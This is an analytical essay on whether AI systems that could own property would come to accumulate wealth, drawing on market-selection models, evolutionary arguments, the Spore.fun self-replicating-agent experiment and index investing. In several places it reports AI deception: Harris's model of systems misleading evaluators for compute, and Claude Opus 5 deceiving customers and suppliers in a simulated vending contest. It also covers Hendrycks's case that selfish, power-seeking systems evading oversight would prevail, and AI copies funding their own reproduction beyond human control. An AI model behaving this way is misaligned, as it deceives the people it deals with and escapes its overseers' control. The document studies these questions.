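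Saving can also outweigh skill in choosing investments. Caldarelli and colleagues simulated a market with 100 assets in which growth-optimal investors competed with followers of the capital asset pricing model, a standard textbook rule. When both groups saved at the same rate, the textbook investors died out in every run. The growth-optimal investors could still win while saving somewhat less, especially when payoffs were volatile, but they lost if the gap in saving rates was too large.

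*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) models a market in which traders who follow emotion or habit never disappear. Disciplined traders profit from the mispricing those traders create, but also help them by keeping prices closer to their proper level and making it easier to buy and sell. Each kind does better when it is rare, so the market settles at a mixture of the two.

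In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined trading costs 0.4 more than habitual trading and makes up 37.5 per cent of the market. If AI removed that extra cost, the share would rise to 62.5 per cent under the model's formula. Habitual traders would not disappear until disciplined trading cost 0.6 less than habitual trading. Zhang also considers a case in which the two kinds of trader harm each other, which he thinks could happen if many traders used similar data and models. Only one kind would then remain, and which one would depend on the market's initial mix.

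Zhang's model has no prices, is not based on data, and does not treat AI traders as a separate group. Traders move between its two kinds according to replicator dynamics, a formula from evolutionary game theory under which a behaviour spreads in proportion to its success. Blume and Easley had already criticised models of this type in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). They suspected that economists often choose the formula "simply because it is there". Zhang's result shows that the two kinds can coexist, but it gives little reason to expect any particular mixture.

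### Investors that learn

An AI investor would revise its beliefs as it learned. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways of learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible models, such as a 60, 70 or 80 per cent chance of some outcome, and shifts its confidence toward those that fit the results. A no-regret learner adjusts its investments according to how they have performed, and does not need a correct list of models.

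Regret is the gap between an investor's growth and the growth that the best fixed division of money would have achieved in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round falls to zero, but its total regret can keep rising slowly. Easley and colleagues prove that an investor survives only if its total regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's. If a Bayesian investor's list of models includes the true one, its expected regret stays below a fixed limit, so it drives out any rival whose regret grows without limit. If the gap between their regrets grew as the logarithm of the number of rounds, the rival's wealth relative to the Bayesian's would fall by a factor of 100 between round 100 and round 10,000.

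The outcome reverses if the Bayesian's list of models doesn't include the true one. The Bayesian then settles on the nearest wrong model and loses a little every round, and its share of wealth eventually falls toward zero against any no-regret learner. In one simulation, the true chance was 70 per cent and the closest model on the Bayesian's list was 80 per cent. The Bayesian still held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but its rival held nearly all of it over the last 500,000 of a million rounds.

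A small error can take a long time to reduce an investor's share of wealth. Easley and colleagues use a bound which implies that an investor whose probability estimate is off by one percentage point loses at least 0.02% a round, on average, relative to someone who knows the truth. The mistaken investor's relative wealth would halve within about 3,500 rounds, or 14 years of betting every trading day. With one bet a year, it could take 3,500 years.

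The true model may well change over such periods. The economist Andrew Lo told Nautilus that selection makes markets efficient only if the environment is stable. Easley and colleagues show that even one change can leave an ordinary Bayesian investor far behind, because the investor has become nearly certain of the old model. They suggest keeping a little weight on every model, or switching to a no-regret method after falling too far behind. Humans could use either remedy as easily as AI systems could.

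### What better forecasts would give AI systems

Suppose AI systems know that an event has a 60 per cent chance while humans believe it has a 55 per cent chance, and both are equally patient. In the ticket market, AI-owned wealth would gain on human wealth by about 0.5 per cent a bet. At that rate, AI systems would take about 2,600 years to turn $1 billion into half of all wealth with one such bet a year, or about ten years with one every trading day. The shorter figure assumes that the bets are independent, that humans never learn, and that AI trades move prices only through the slow change in wealth.

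Humans could learn from prices, which would come to reflect AI systems' forecasts as those systems grew richer. An investor who divided money exactly as the market did would keep a constant share of the market, which is roughly what an index fund offers. Mailath and Sandroni (2000) found in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* that whether better-informed investors drive out the rest depends on the kind of information and on how much noise is in the economy. Humans who kept relying on their own inferior forecasts would be most at risk of being driven out.

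Evolutionary finance, which studies competition among investment rules, offers humans a further defence. Zhitlukhin (2019), in *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition*, constructs a rule that keeps its user's share of total wealth above some positive level whatever rivals do. In its simplest form, the rule divides the user's money among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of total payoffs. The user doesn't need to know rivals' strategies, so even a cleverer AI could not reduce to nothing the wealth share of a human who followed the rule. But the guaranteed share might be tiny, and the user must know the true probabilities. Zhitlukhin also assumes that everybody invests the same fraction of their wealth, so the rule gives no protection against AI systems that save more.

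All these results assume that property rights are secure. In Blume and Easley's model, every investor receives an income forever, but some end up consuming almost nothing because they have already sold their future income to others. That can happen only if courts enforce every debt indefinitely. Humans who had promised nearly all their future income to AI systems might default or vote to cancel the debts.

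The investors in these models also live forever, keep the same preferences and never multiply. Blume and Easley stress that their work is "distinctly not biological" and see no counterpart in it to genetic inheritance. In the models, wealth moves among a fixed set of owners, whereas developers copy, retrain and delete AI systems.

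## Whether AI systems would evolve toward accumulating wealth

AI systems that save persistently could come to hold a larger share of wealth in two ways. Their fortunes could grow, as a good investor's does, or people and machines could make more systems like them. The second process would be evolution by natural selection, in which members of a population vary, pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. Patel had this process in mind when he compared AI systems with humans, who evolved.

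### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has made the best-known case that AI systems will evolve in this way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation:** members of the population differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions tend to resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

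Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how often variants are copied, none of which requires DNA. Companies and armies adapt AI systems to different jobs, which creates variation. Developers build new systems out of old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before, so traits are inherited. The systems that users like get copied or imitated.

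Hendrycks then argues that competition will favour selfish systems. Selfish behaviour, in his sense, spreads a system at the expense of others and need not be intentional. A male lion, for example, leaves more offspring by killing another male's cubs. Similarly, an AI system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will usually do better and rival companies will adopt it. Hendrycks expects those companies to cut back on human checks as well, to save time and money, and thinks they may give their systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He expects the most successful systems to seek power and influence, since both help them achieve their goals.

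Even if AI systems owned nothing, Hendrycks could be right that they would evolve to behave selfishly, because a system can spread to every firm in an industry while the profit goes to the firms' shareholders.

He also expects AI evolution to be very fast, with millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. But if a system has to pay for its copies out of savings, they can spread only as fast as those savings grow. Suppose two families of insurance claims checkers each earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. One family spends all of its earnings on more copies and the other spends half, so they grow by 20 and 10 per cent a year. If the first family starts as one in every thousand copies, it will take about 69 years to reach half under the growth-gap rule, however quickly the software can be copied. If free copying has already pushed pay down to running costs, neither family has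 any savings to spend on copies.

### Models, copies and companies

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product, but Microsoft still owned that product. An AI model could likewise spread widely without owning anything.

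A single running copy of an AI system could have its own bank account. If it saved $40,000 and its operator then deleted it, its thrift would have no further effect unless it could leave the money to a similar system. Copies of one model also start with the same dispositions, so selection has almost no variation to act on until their memories or instructions diverge.

A company could also have the habit of saving. For example, an AI-run warehouse company whose charter requires it to reinvest all its profit could replace its AI system every year and go on saving, because the charter stays in force. This satisfies Hendrycks's retention condition, which requires successive versions to resemble each other but does not require reproduction. However, the trait that spreads is a legal rule, and the AI system running the company need not care about wealth.

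A company that grows without producing offspring is also an odd case of evolution. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich consider this kind of growth, as in empires and human societies, a marginal example. Such growth is more like the market selection of investors.

### Dogs, aircraft and AI systems

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from a few parents, with small variations, and succeed because of those traits rather than luck. AI development differs because developers borrow ideas from competitors, sometimes redesign a system from the ground up, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make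 it.

Boudry and Friederich think the biggest difference is that people decide which AI systems survive. They compare this with the domestication of animals, which biologists usually define by human control over reproduction. Many dog breeders want a calm, obedient pet, so they kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. The dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit their temperament and reproduce at different rates, and they become meeker.

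Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing his definition of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which includes dog breeding, to show that AI systems will undergo natural selection. He then predicts that they will be selfish, but selfishness is typical only of blind selection, where nobody is choosing. In an appendix, Hendrycks plays down the distinction between blind selection and breeding because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree with him about biology, but think the distinction determines what AI systems will be like.

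Hendrycks would answer that developers do not have a free choice, because a company that insists on cautious AI systems will lose to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. But for most of history breeders also knew nothing about genes, and while they sometimes got poisonous potatoes by accident, their ignorance did not favour selfishness in particular.

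Aviation is weaker evidence that human selection would keep AI systems from accumulating wealth than that it would make them safe. Passengers reward safe airlines because they don't want to die, but investors want AI systems that accumulate wealth, provided that the investors get the money. An investment fund would keep the trading systems that made its account grow fastest and discard the rest. Those systems would be domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, and the fund would still be entitled to the returns. If a legislature later allowed such systems to own property, they would already be in the habit of accumulating wealth, as Patel's argument requires. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since people breed fighting dogs and armies could select AI systems for lethality.

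An AI system might also work out what its developers wanted and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system with selfish aims would bother, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a reason to doubt this reply. In his model, AI systems design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If misleading the human evaluators gets a system more computing power than its real ability would, selection increases both ability and deception. Deception in the model is a trait that some successors have, and it spreads without anyone intending it. However, Harris assumes that deception gets a system more computing power, and evaluators who caught it often enough would select against it.

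Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. A system can raise its bank balance, which may look like an objective result, by deceiving customers and suppliers, as Claude Opus 5 did in the simulated vending contest.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce dangerous, power-hungry systems if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing time. They add that intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind competition.

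The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this situation may be close. Their 2026 paper (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their view that the point at which AI can evolve toward greater complexity may matter more than human-level intelligence. Boudry replied in a published commentary that they had overstated how near the danger was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying affordable protection against serious harm. This supports taking precautions now but does not settle which scenario is more likely.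 Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

### When an AI system pays for its own copies

Whether an AI system can own assets would help determine whether it is domesticated, which usually means that people control its reproduction. At present, a developer runs more copies of a model when customers will pay for them. A system with its own money could rent computers and run copies that no customer had asked for, so it would no longer be domesticated.

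Customers would keep their influence over which AI systems get copied until those systems could live off their assets. Reaching that point would take far longer than gaining the right to own assets. A claims checker with no savings that annoyed insurers would lose its income and could not afford another copy. But suppose it had already saved $1 million and bought land that brought in 5 per cent a year. At $1 an hour, a copy costs $8,760 a year to run, so the $50,000 in rent would keep five copies running indefinitely. The tenants paying that rent would have no reason to care whether the copies were useful or honest.

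Having money would not give an AI system the right to copy itself. The developer usually owns the model's weights and could refuse to license more copies. Müller and his co-authors want AI reproduction to stay under central human control, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research writes in its summary that this control must be "absolute and complete." A legislature could follow that advice and still let AI systems own property. Individual AI systems could then grow richer, but they could not spend their money on making more copies of themselves.

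### How much of the habit successors inherit

Selection changes a population only to the extent that successors inherit the trait. Animal breeders estimate the effect with the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

In the breeder's equation, the selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and heritability is the fraction of that difference that appears in their offspring. *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) calls the equation a cornerstone of quantitative genetics but proposes a more accurate version for some kinds of selection.

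Suppose AI systems save 30 per cent of their income on average, and the ones that leave successors save 40 per cent. The selection differential is 10 percentage points. If heritability is 0.2, the next generation saves 2 points more than the last, and if heritability is 0.9, it saves 9 points more.

| Heritability | Average saving after one generation | After five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 40% |
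| 0.9 | 39% | 75% |

The last column assumes that the selection differential stays at 10 points each time. In practice it would shrink as the systems became more alike. Perfect copying would preserve thrift but create no new variation, so eventually there would be no differences left for selection to act on.

Harris uses a more general formula, the Price equation, which adds two separate effects:

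change in average = effect of selection + average change between parent and successor

If selection raises average saving from 30 to 40 per cent and heritability is 0.2, the successors save 32 per cent on average. In animals, chance and upbringing cause much of this loss. In AI systems, it would depend largely on how developers trained the next model. A developer that wanted useful software and didn't care about thrift might erase most of the increase.

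Property rights could raise heritability in a few ways. A rich AI system could pay to keep an exact copy of itself running after its developer moved on to a newer model. It could hire engineers to build a successor and test whether the successor saved. It could also put its fortune in a company whose charter required saving, whatever software the company used. The Hungarian centre adds that AI systems, unlike animals, could pass on traits they had acquired, so a system that learned to save might pass the habit directly to its successors.

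An exact copy, however, would soon become obsolete. If newer models did the same work for half the price, the old one would have to draw on its capital to keep running or switch to a successor. Somebody else would probably have trained that successor, since training a leading model is extremely expensive. So property rights alone might not move AI systems far from the 0.2 case. Moving toward 0.9 would also require control over the weights and enough money to shape the next generation.

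High heritability speeds up change in whichever direction selection favours. Guive Assadi expects developers to build AI systems that willingly hand over their pay. If developers and customers preferred such systems, the ones they copied might save 5 points less than average. Saving would then fall by 1 point a generation at a heritability of 0.2, and by 4.5 points at 0.9. Property rights would favour accumulation only if systems that saved more also left more successors.

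Harris shows that even successful systems may have unsuccessful descendants. In his model, fitness is the computing power that humans allocate to a system's successors, and it can fall indefinitely if each system designs one worse than itself. Long-run success depends on the average success of the whole line of descendants, multiplied from one generation to the next. For example, a line that quadruples in one generation and shrinks to a tenth of its size in the next has lost 60 per cent of its members, so it does worse than a line that grows by 10 per cent each generation.

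He then adds that fitness does rise to the highest level the systems can reach if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which goes on reproducing itself unchanged. An AI system with money and control of its weights could pay to make such a copy. But Harris's systems do not communicate or adjust to what humans and other AI systems do, whereas a real government might notice a locked line of AI savers and stop it.

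### Spore.fun

Programmers have tried to build software that pays for its own reproduction. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) describes a program, tested on a practice network in 2022, that was meant to exist for its own sake rather than as a tool for humans. Spore.fun, a larger experiment that began in December 2024, used real money. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing, designed it as a contest where AI agents had to support themselves financially and reproduce, or die.

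In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied an AI agent and its descendants for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced its descendants' transactions and interviewed the developers. Each agent issued its own joke cryptocurrency, promoted it on the social network X and paid for computing from its treasury. Each ran inside a sealed part of a processor that hid the agent's private keys even from the machine's owner.

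If an agent's coin reached a total valuation of $500,000, the agent could create offspring with randomly altered settings, such as how often to post. If the coin didn't reach that figure within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common fund. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), people who held the parent's coin voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring.

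| Generation | Agents | Average number of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

By May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped running, leaving only the original agent. Its coin had a market value of $1.1 million, but its wallet held about $114,000.

The rules rewarded publicity more than saving, because an agent's eligibility to reproduce depended on its coin's valuation, not on the money it had kept. Hu and Rong found that waves of speculation affected the agents' prospects more than anything in their design did. Under Godfrey-Smith's framework, that makes the process less Darwinian, because success depended less on traits an agent could pass on.

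Inheritance also looked weak. The first two offspring, Adam and Eve, had identical code but different memories of their online conversations. When a developer proposed giving their children features chosen by the community, Adam rejected any human involvement and Eve welcomed it. Tong then drew up separate rules for their descendants. Adam's would compete without protection, while Eve's would set aside fixed parts of their treasuries for running costs and a share of profits for their parents. Eve's rules came closer to thrift, but neither agent's descendants survived long enough to show whether thrift helped.

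The agents were also subject to human control. Traders known as snipers bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, and Hu and Rong report that this wiped out one generation. The developers wrote the defences against sniping and kept a switch that could kill any agent. X limited how often the agents could post and could suspend their accounts. Spore.fun shows that software can pay for its own copies, at least during a craze, but it didn't run long enough or independently enough to show what goals such software would evolve to pursue.

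### What selection does to values

A system can accumulate wealth without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose three AI systems each start with $100 and earn 8 per cent a year. The first wants as much computing power as possible. The second wants to pay for ballet a century from now, and the third pays for ballet every year.

| What the system does | Yearly growth | Wealth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
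| Saves everything because it wants computing power | 8% | $220,000 |
| Saves everything for ballet later | 8% | $220,000 |
| Spends a quarter of its income on ballet each year | 6% | $34,000 |

Selection by wealth cannot favor either of the first two systems over the other, because they behave identically. It works only against the third, which spends now. Patel made a similar point when he said that it doesn't matter what a greedy system is greedy for. He may well be right in his larger claim that the savers' preferences would come to direct the economy, but selection reveals little about those preferences beyond a willingness to wait.

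This is some comfort to anyone who fears that competition would leave a world full of machines that value only growth. A system that cared about human welfare could save for as long as competition required and then spend the money on people. But the same point limits how much reassurance Boudry and Friederich can offer. They mention the argument, made by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom among others, that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems may seek both without having evolved to do so. They set it aside as outside their paper's scope. If it is right, an AI system bred to be entirely unselfish could still accumulate capital because its owner had given it a long-term goal.

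Some values cannot be postponed. A system that wants to help people alive today has to spend money now. A system that values honesty and respect for the law has to act on them while it accumulates wealth, and Hendrycks expects this to put it at a disadvantage. If honesty lowered a system's growth by one percentage point a year, then after a century it would have about 37 per cent as much wealth as an equally patient but dishonest rival that started with the same amount. A reputation for honesty might be worth more than that. If it were not, selection would weaken scruples and concern for the present, but not distant goals.

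A patient system must also be able to stop saving. If a system with 90 per cent of all wealth began spending 2 per cent of its fortune a year on ballet, while its rivals earned the same return and spent nothing, its share would fall to half after about 110 years. A system that wanted to stay ahead for ever would have to keep postponing that spending, and its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a system that loved wealth. If the competition ended, or if the system cared more about ballet than about its rank, it could accept the loss.

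Selection might still produce a direct desire for wealth in systems that plan badly. Evolution has made animals act on hunger and fear rather than on calculations of how many descendants they will have. Developers who rewarded a simple trading system for every increase in its balance might make it seek a larger balance for its own sake. A more capable system could behave the same way because it had reasoned that money would help it achieve its goals, so observers could not tell from a system's savings alone why it was saving.

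### Selection among people

Imas told Patel that evolution might push humans the other way. He thought a person with something like a moral objection to replacing human contact with a machine was clearly more likely to find a mate and have children than a person who is happy to deal with an AI. People's preference for human company might therefore grow stronger over the generations, which would increase demand for services where a human's presence matters. Imas offered this only as a possibility, and he had no reason to think that an independent AI system would share the preference.

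Patel answered that it would depend on how people reproduce in the future. He also mentioned Elon Musk as a very rich person with little attachment to human workers in particular. Trammell noted that Musk has also had many children, so having children and wanting ever more capital can go together.

Trammell's main reply was that slow reproduction might not matter much if people could live forever. Children increase the number of people with a trait, but they do not by themselves increase the wealth behind it. Suppose a sociable couple has $1 million, and their family doubles in number every 30 years while its wealth only keeps pace with the economy. After 300 years, ignoring what spouses bring in, about 1,000 descendants per original member would share a fortune as large, relative to the economy, as $1 million is today. If a childless person also began with $1 million and never died, and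 their wealth outgrew the economy by 3 per cent a year, they would have the equivalent of $7.1 billion. Their preferences would have far more money behind them than the family's, though the family would have far more votes. Imas agreed that living forever was "key" and would change a lot in his own account.

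## Whether human owners could keep pace

The immortal saver in that comparison is human, which points to the main economic objection to Patel's argument. Humans start with nearly all the world's wealth. They can buy the same assets AI systems can, and if AI systems are better investors, humans can hire them.

Suppose AI managers can raise the return on warehouses from 8 to 12 per cent. A pension fund that hires one for its $100 million warehouse company earns an extra $4 million a year before paying for the manager. If each copy of the manager costs $1 an hour to run, as an AI claims checker does, a hundred copies running around the clock would cost less than $900,000 a year. Because copying the manager is free, competition would keep the fee close to that cost. An AI system that owned a similar company would earn the same 12 per cent and pay for the same computing. Better management would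 therefore make both owners richer at the same rate, without changing how capital is divided between them.

Trammell and Patel expect that anyone with a given budget for investment advice will get the best advice that budget can buy. Larger funds could still have an advantage. Those hundred copies cost the pension fund about 0.9 per cent of its assets a year, but they would cost a $10 billion fund only 0.009 per cent if they could manage that much money just as well. Small owners would have to pool their money to get the same rate. Trammell and Patel also allow that an automated version of the trading firm Jane Street might do better than others for a while, using private knowledge it had built up, but they expect such knowledge to go out of date. The Knights Templar, for example, were big investors in their day but would probably not do especially well if given a future computing budget.

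### Christiano's model

In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers whether machines would make the distribution of wealth permanent. He starts from a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls today's resources also controls what they produce tomorrow. He asks which values the resources serve, because one person or organisation can have several that conflict. In this model, people whose values mostly concern the future reinvest everything. The share of resources serving other values shrinks until nearly all resources serve the future-focused ones, and then the distribution stops changing. Someone who held 1 per cent of the world's resources at that point would keep 1 per cent for a very long time.

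The model does not fit the present world. Christiano thinks this is mostly because people are the most important resource, and no amount of capital gives anyone control over the next generation. He lists four ways a 1 per cent holding erodes today and explains why each might disappear.

| Why a 1 per cent holding erodes today | What could change with machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| The next generation forms its own values | Owners, or earlier machines, choose the values of new machines |
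| Most income is wages, so 1 per cent of capital earns only about 0.3 per cent of world output | The holder owns about 1 per cent of the machines and receives 1 per cent of what they earn |
| Governments tax or confiscate the income | Machines gain political representation, including those that share the holder's values |
| The owner dies, and later managers want different things | A machine with the owner's values, or copies of it, manages the fortune indefinitely |

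Workers' spending would determine most of what the economy produced, but the holder's share of capital need not fall. If the world saves a quarter of its output, someone who reinvests that 0.3 per cent of output supplies 1.2 per cent of the new capital, and so increases their share.

If Christiano is right, human owners could keep their share by reinvesting as much as anyone else and giving their machines the right values. He thought owners would "probably, eventually" be able to choose those values. He feared that before then, much of the world's influence might pass to machines with alien values, without any sudden catastrophe. He considered this account plausible but far from certain.

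Political representation for machines is a doubtful way to help human owners keep pace, because a legislature that gave machines votes would probably also let them own property, and they could then save for themselves.

Christiano also considered wealth that owners lose by chance. If the world grows by 2 per cent a year but accidents destroy 1 per cent of everything, each owner's wealth grows by 1 per cent. If somebody else finds what an owner loses, finding it is profitable, and a person with 1 per cent of the world's resources can own 1 per cent of the finders. This is a good answer to Beren's argument that AI agents would keep part of the gain from every deal, as long as the agents are somebody's property. But nobody can buy an AI system that is a legal person, so such a system would keep whatever it found.

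### Owning a slice of everything

An owner can share in the growth of AI businesses without understanding them, for example through an index fund, which holds many assets in proportion to their market value. A fund that held every asset in the world this way would earn the average return on all wealth, no matter who the best investors were.

Suppose a country's assets return 8 per cent on average, and AI systems own a tenth of them and earn 12 per cent by choosing well. The other nine-tenths must then average about 7.6 per cent. If humans hold half of that remainder through an index of all the country's assets, they still earn 8 per cent. Humans who pick their own investments earn only about 7.1 per cent, because the AI systems' extra profit comes from those who trade against them.

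Once wages are too small to matter, the share of a fairly small index holder changes each year by roughly

others' spending − own spending − fees − shortfall from missed assets

with each term measured as a percentage of wealth. If AI systems and other owners spend 1 per cent and an index holder spends 3 per cent and pays a fee of 0.1 per cent, the holder's share shrinks by 2.1 per cent a year. Someone who spent as little as the others would lose only the fee, and would still have 95 per cent of the original share after 50 years. With a fee of 1 per cent, the figure would be 61 per cent.

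Few people, however, own anything close to a complete index. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The richest 1 per cent of households held 54 per cent of publicly traded shares in 2023, and the bottom half held 1 per cent. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half, and Trammell and Patel consider it unusually badly suited to an automated economy. A cheap house in Kansas City does not help make robots or computers, and the very rich will not want it. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so very little of its price is for land as such. Humans as a group could therefore keep their share of the world's capital even if most individuals lost theirs.

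### Land and factories

Beren Millidge, who expects AI agents to dilute the human share of wealth, thinks owning capital today is a poor guarantee of owning it later. He compares humans to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Capital was mostly farmland then, and aristocrats owned nearly all of it and also controlled politics. They seemed best placed to profit from factories, canals and railways, which needed huge investments, but within one or two hundred years they were minor players or irrelevant.

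Beren's explanation is that most of the growth happened in kinds of capital that the landowners did not have. A factory was riskier than a farm, but it could earn far more and was much easier to expand. Many industrialists began with a small loan, bought one factory or mine, and paid for the next out of its profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. He expects AI systems, computing power and other assets that nobody can yet predict to outgrow existing capital in a similar way. A fund that tracked today's largest companies would then miss much of the growth, just as an aristocrat would have missed it by buying a piece of every farm.

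Landowners also found it harder to charge industrialists than farmers. They knew what a field would yield, so they could charge a farmer nearly everything he produced beyond a bare living. But suppose a field is worth £50 a year to any farmer and £500 to a mill owner. A landlord who knows only farming, and has to compete with other landlords, may accept £60. The mill owner keeps £440 and can build another mill. Beren thinks human investors would make the same mistake with AI businesses they did not understand.

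Matthew Barnett used the same comparison in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025). Lukas Finnveden replied that aristocrats' share of wealth had fallen because other people earned wages, and he saw no other way it could have happened. Like Hanson, he expected copying to push AI systems' wages down to subsistence. Humans might eventually earn no significant wages either, but they would start with all the wealth. Barnett answered that AI systems would start work when capital was plentiful and workers relatively scarce, so they might earn more than subsistence at first. Regulation that made new AI systems costly to create could keep their pay higher indefinitely.

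Finnveden's reply does not quite cover the mill owner, whose £440 is profit rather than wages. But unlike the landowners, who could not own the mill owner, human investors can own an AI system that is good at starting businesses and receive its profits without knowing anything about those businesses. The comparison with the aristocracy is much stronger for AI systems that own themselves.

An ordinary index might also capture more of the growth than Beren expects. Imas told Patel that most of the benefits of electricity went to the people and firms that used it, and relatively little went to the companies that supplied it. If AI follows that pattern, companies will stay in the index by using AI well, and index holders will share in the gains. But with social media, the platforms kept the profits. Imas thought much would depend on open models, whose weights anyone can download. If they stay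 six to nine months behind the best private models, every company will soon have the same technology. Patel was less sure, since a few big technology firms already make up a growing part of the American share index.

### Growth in private companies

The best returns may come from companies that most people cannot invest in. Trammell and Patel call this the privatization of returns. They calculate that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. A significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, often by taking customers from established ones. While these firms are private, the profit goes to their founders, early employees and large investors.

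Trammell and Patel give two reasons why this could continue. First, a company's value increasingly depends on technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and publishing the details would help competitors. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more for a stake than the public will. Second, extreme inequality would give companies less reason to sell shares to the public, because if a few people had nearly all the money, a company would gain little by raising the rest.

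How much everyone else loses depends on how much faster private firms grow than public ones. Suppose private firms start with 19 per cent of all capital, never list their shares, and grow 10 percentage points a year faster. After 20 years, someone who owned only public shares would have 45 per cent of their original share of wealth. If the gap were 2 points, they would have 91 per cent.

Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that indexing was already fairly easy, because private companies made up well under 20 per cent of the market value of American firms above a very small size. He expected the leading AI companies to go public soon, and thought AI might reduce the burden of disclosure that discourages companies from listing.

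Anthropic listed five months later, on 19 November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The company could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days.

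Anthropic's listing supports Trammell's forecast, but it came late in the company's growth. Early investors had already received the gains from its rise in value to $1.1 trillion, and the public offering covered only about 7 per cent of the company. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to a fifth of the offered shares were for small investors, which is at most 1.5 per cent of Anthropic. Some people had owned a little of the company indirectly for longer, because ordinary index funds hold shares in Amazon and Google, which each had a stake worth more than $100 billion.

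So far, the gains from the growth of private companies have gone to founders, employees, funds and other companies, and humans ultimately own those funds and companies. Private markets would shift wealth from humans to AI systems only if AI systems held stakes in private companies.

### Stakes that founders keep

Even a fund that could buy into every private company would lose some share when new firms appeared, because founders receive stakes they did not pay for. Suppose existing wealth totals $100 trillion and the fund owns 1 per cent of it. During a year, founders start companies that become worth $5 trillion. Outside investors put in $2 trillion and get 40 per cent, and the founders keep the other 60 per cent, worth $3 trillion, in return for their ideas. Total wealth is now $103 trillion, and the fund's $1 trillion is 0.97 per cent of it.

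If the same thing happened every year, in proportion to total wealth, the index holder would have about 23 per cent of the original share after 50 years, even if the holder invested in every new company at a fair price and spent nothing.

Today the founders are human, and their heirs face the same dilution later. If AI systems could found companies and own shares in them, they could acquire capital without saving any first. This may be the best route for an AI system whose wages had fallen to the level of its running costs.

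Competition would probably shrink AI founders' stakes, though. A human founder can ask for 60 per cent because investors cannot easily find someone else with the same ability and ideas. If the founder is an AI system that anyone can run, an investor can ask another copy to start the company for 10 per cent, or for the cost of its computing. The investor could also own the system outright and have it try to start hundreds of companies at once. AI founders could keep large stakes only if they had something others could not copy, such as private data or a trusted name.

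### Managers that owners cannot judge

Owning a share of a company does not guarantee receiving a fair share of what it earns. Managers can overpay themselves, expand the company needlessly, or favour their friends. Beren expects owners to have even less control over AI managers, which could also coordinate more easily with one another. Index investors are especially weak overseers because each company is such a small part of their holdings that it is hardly worth watching closely.

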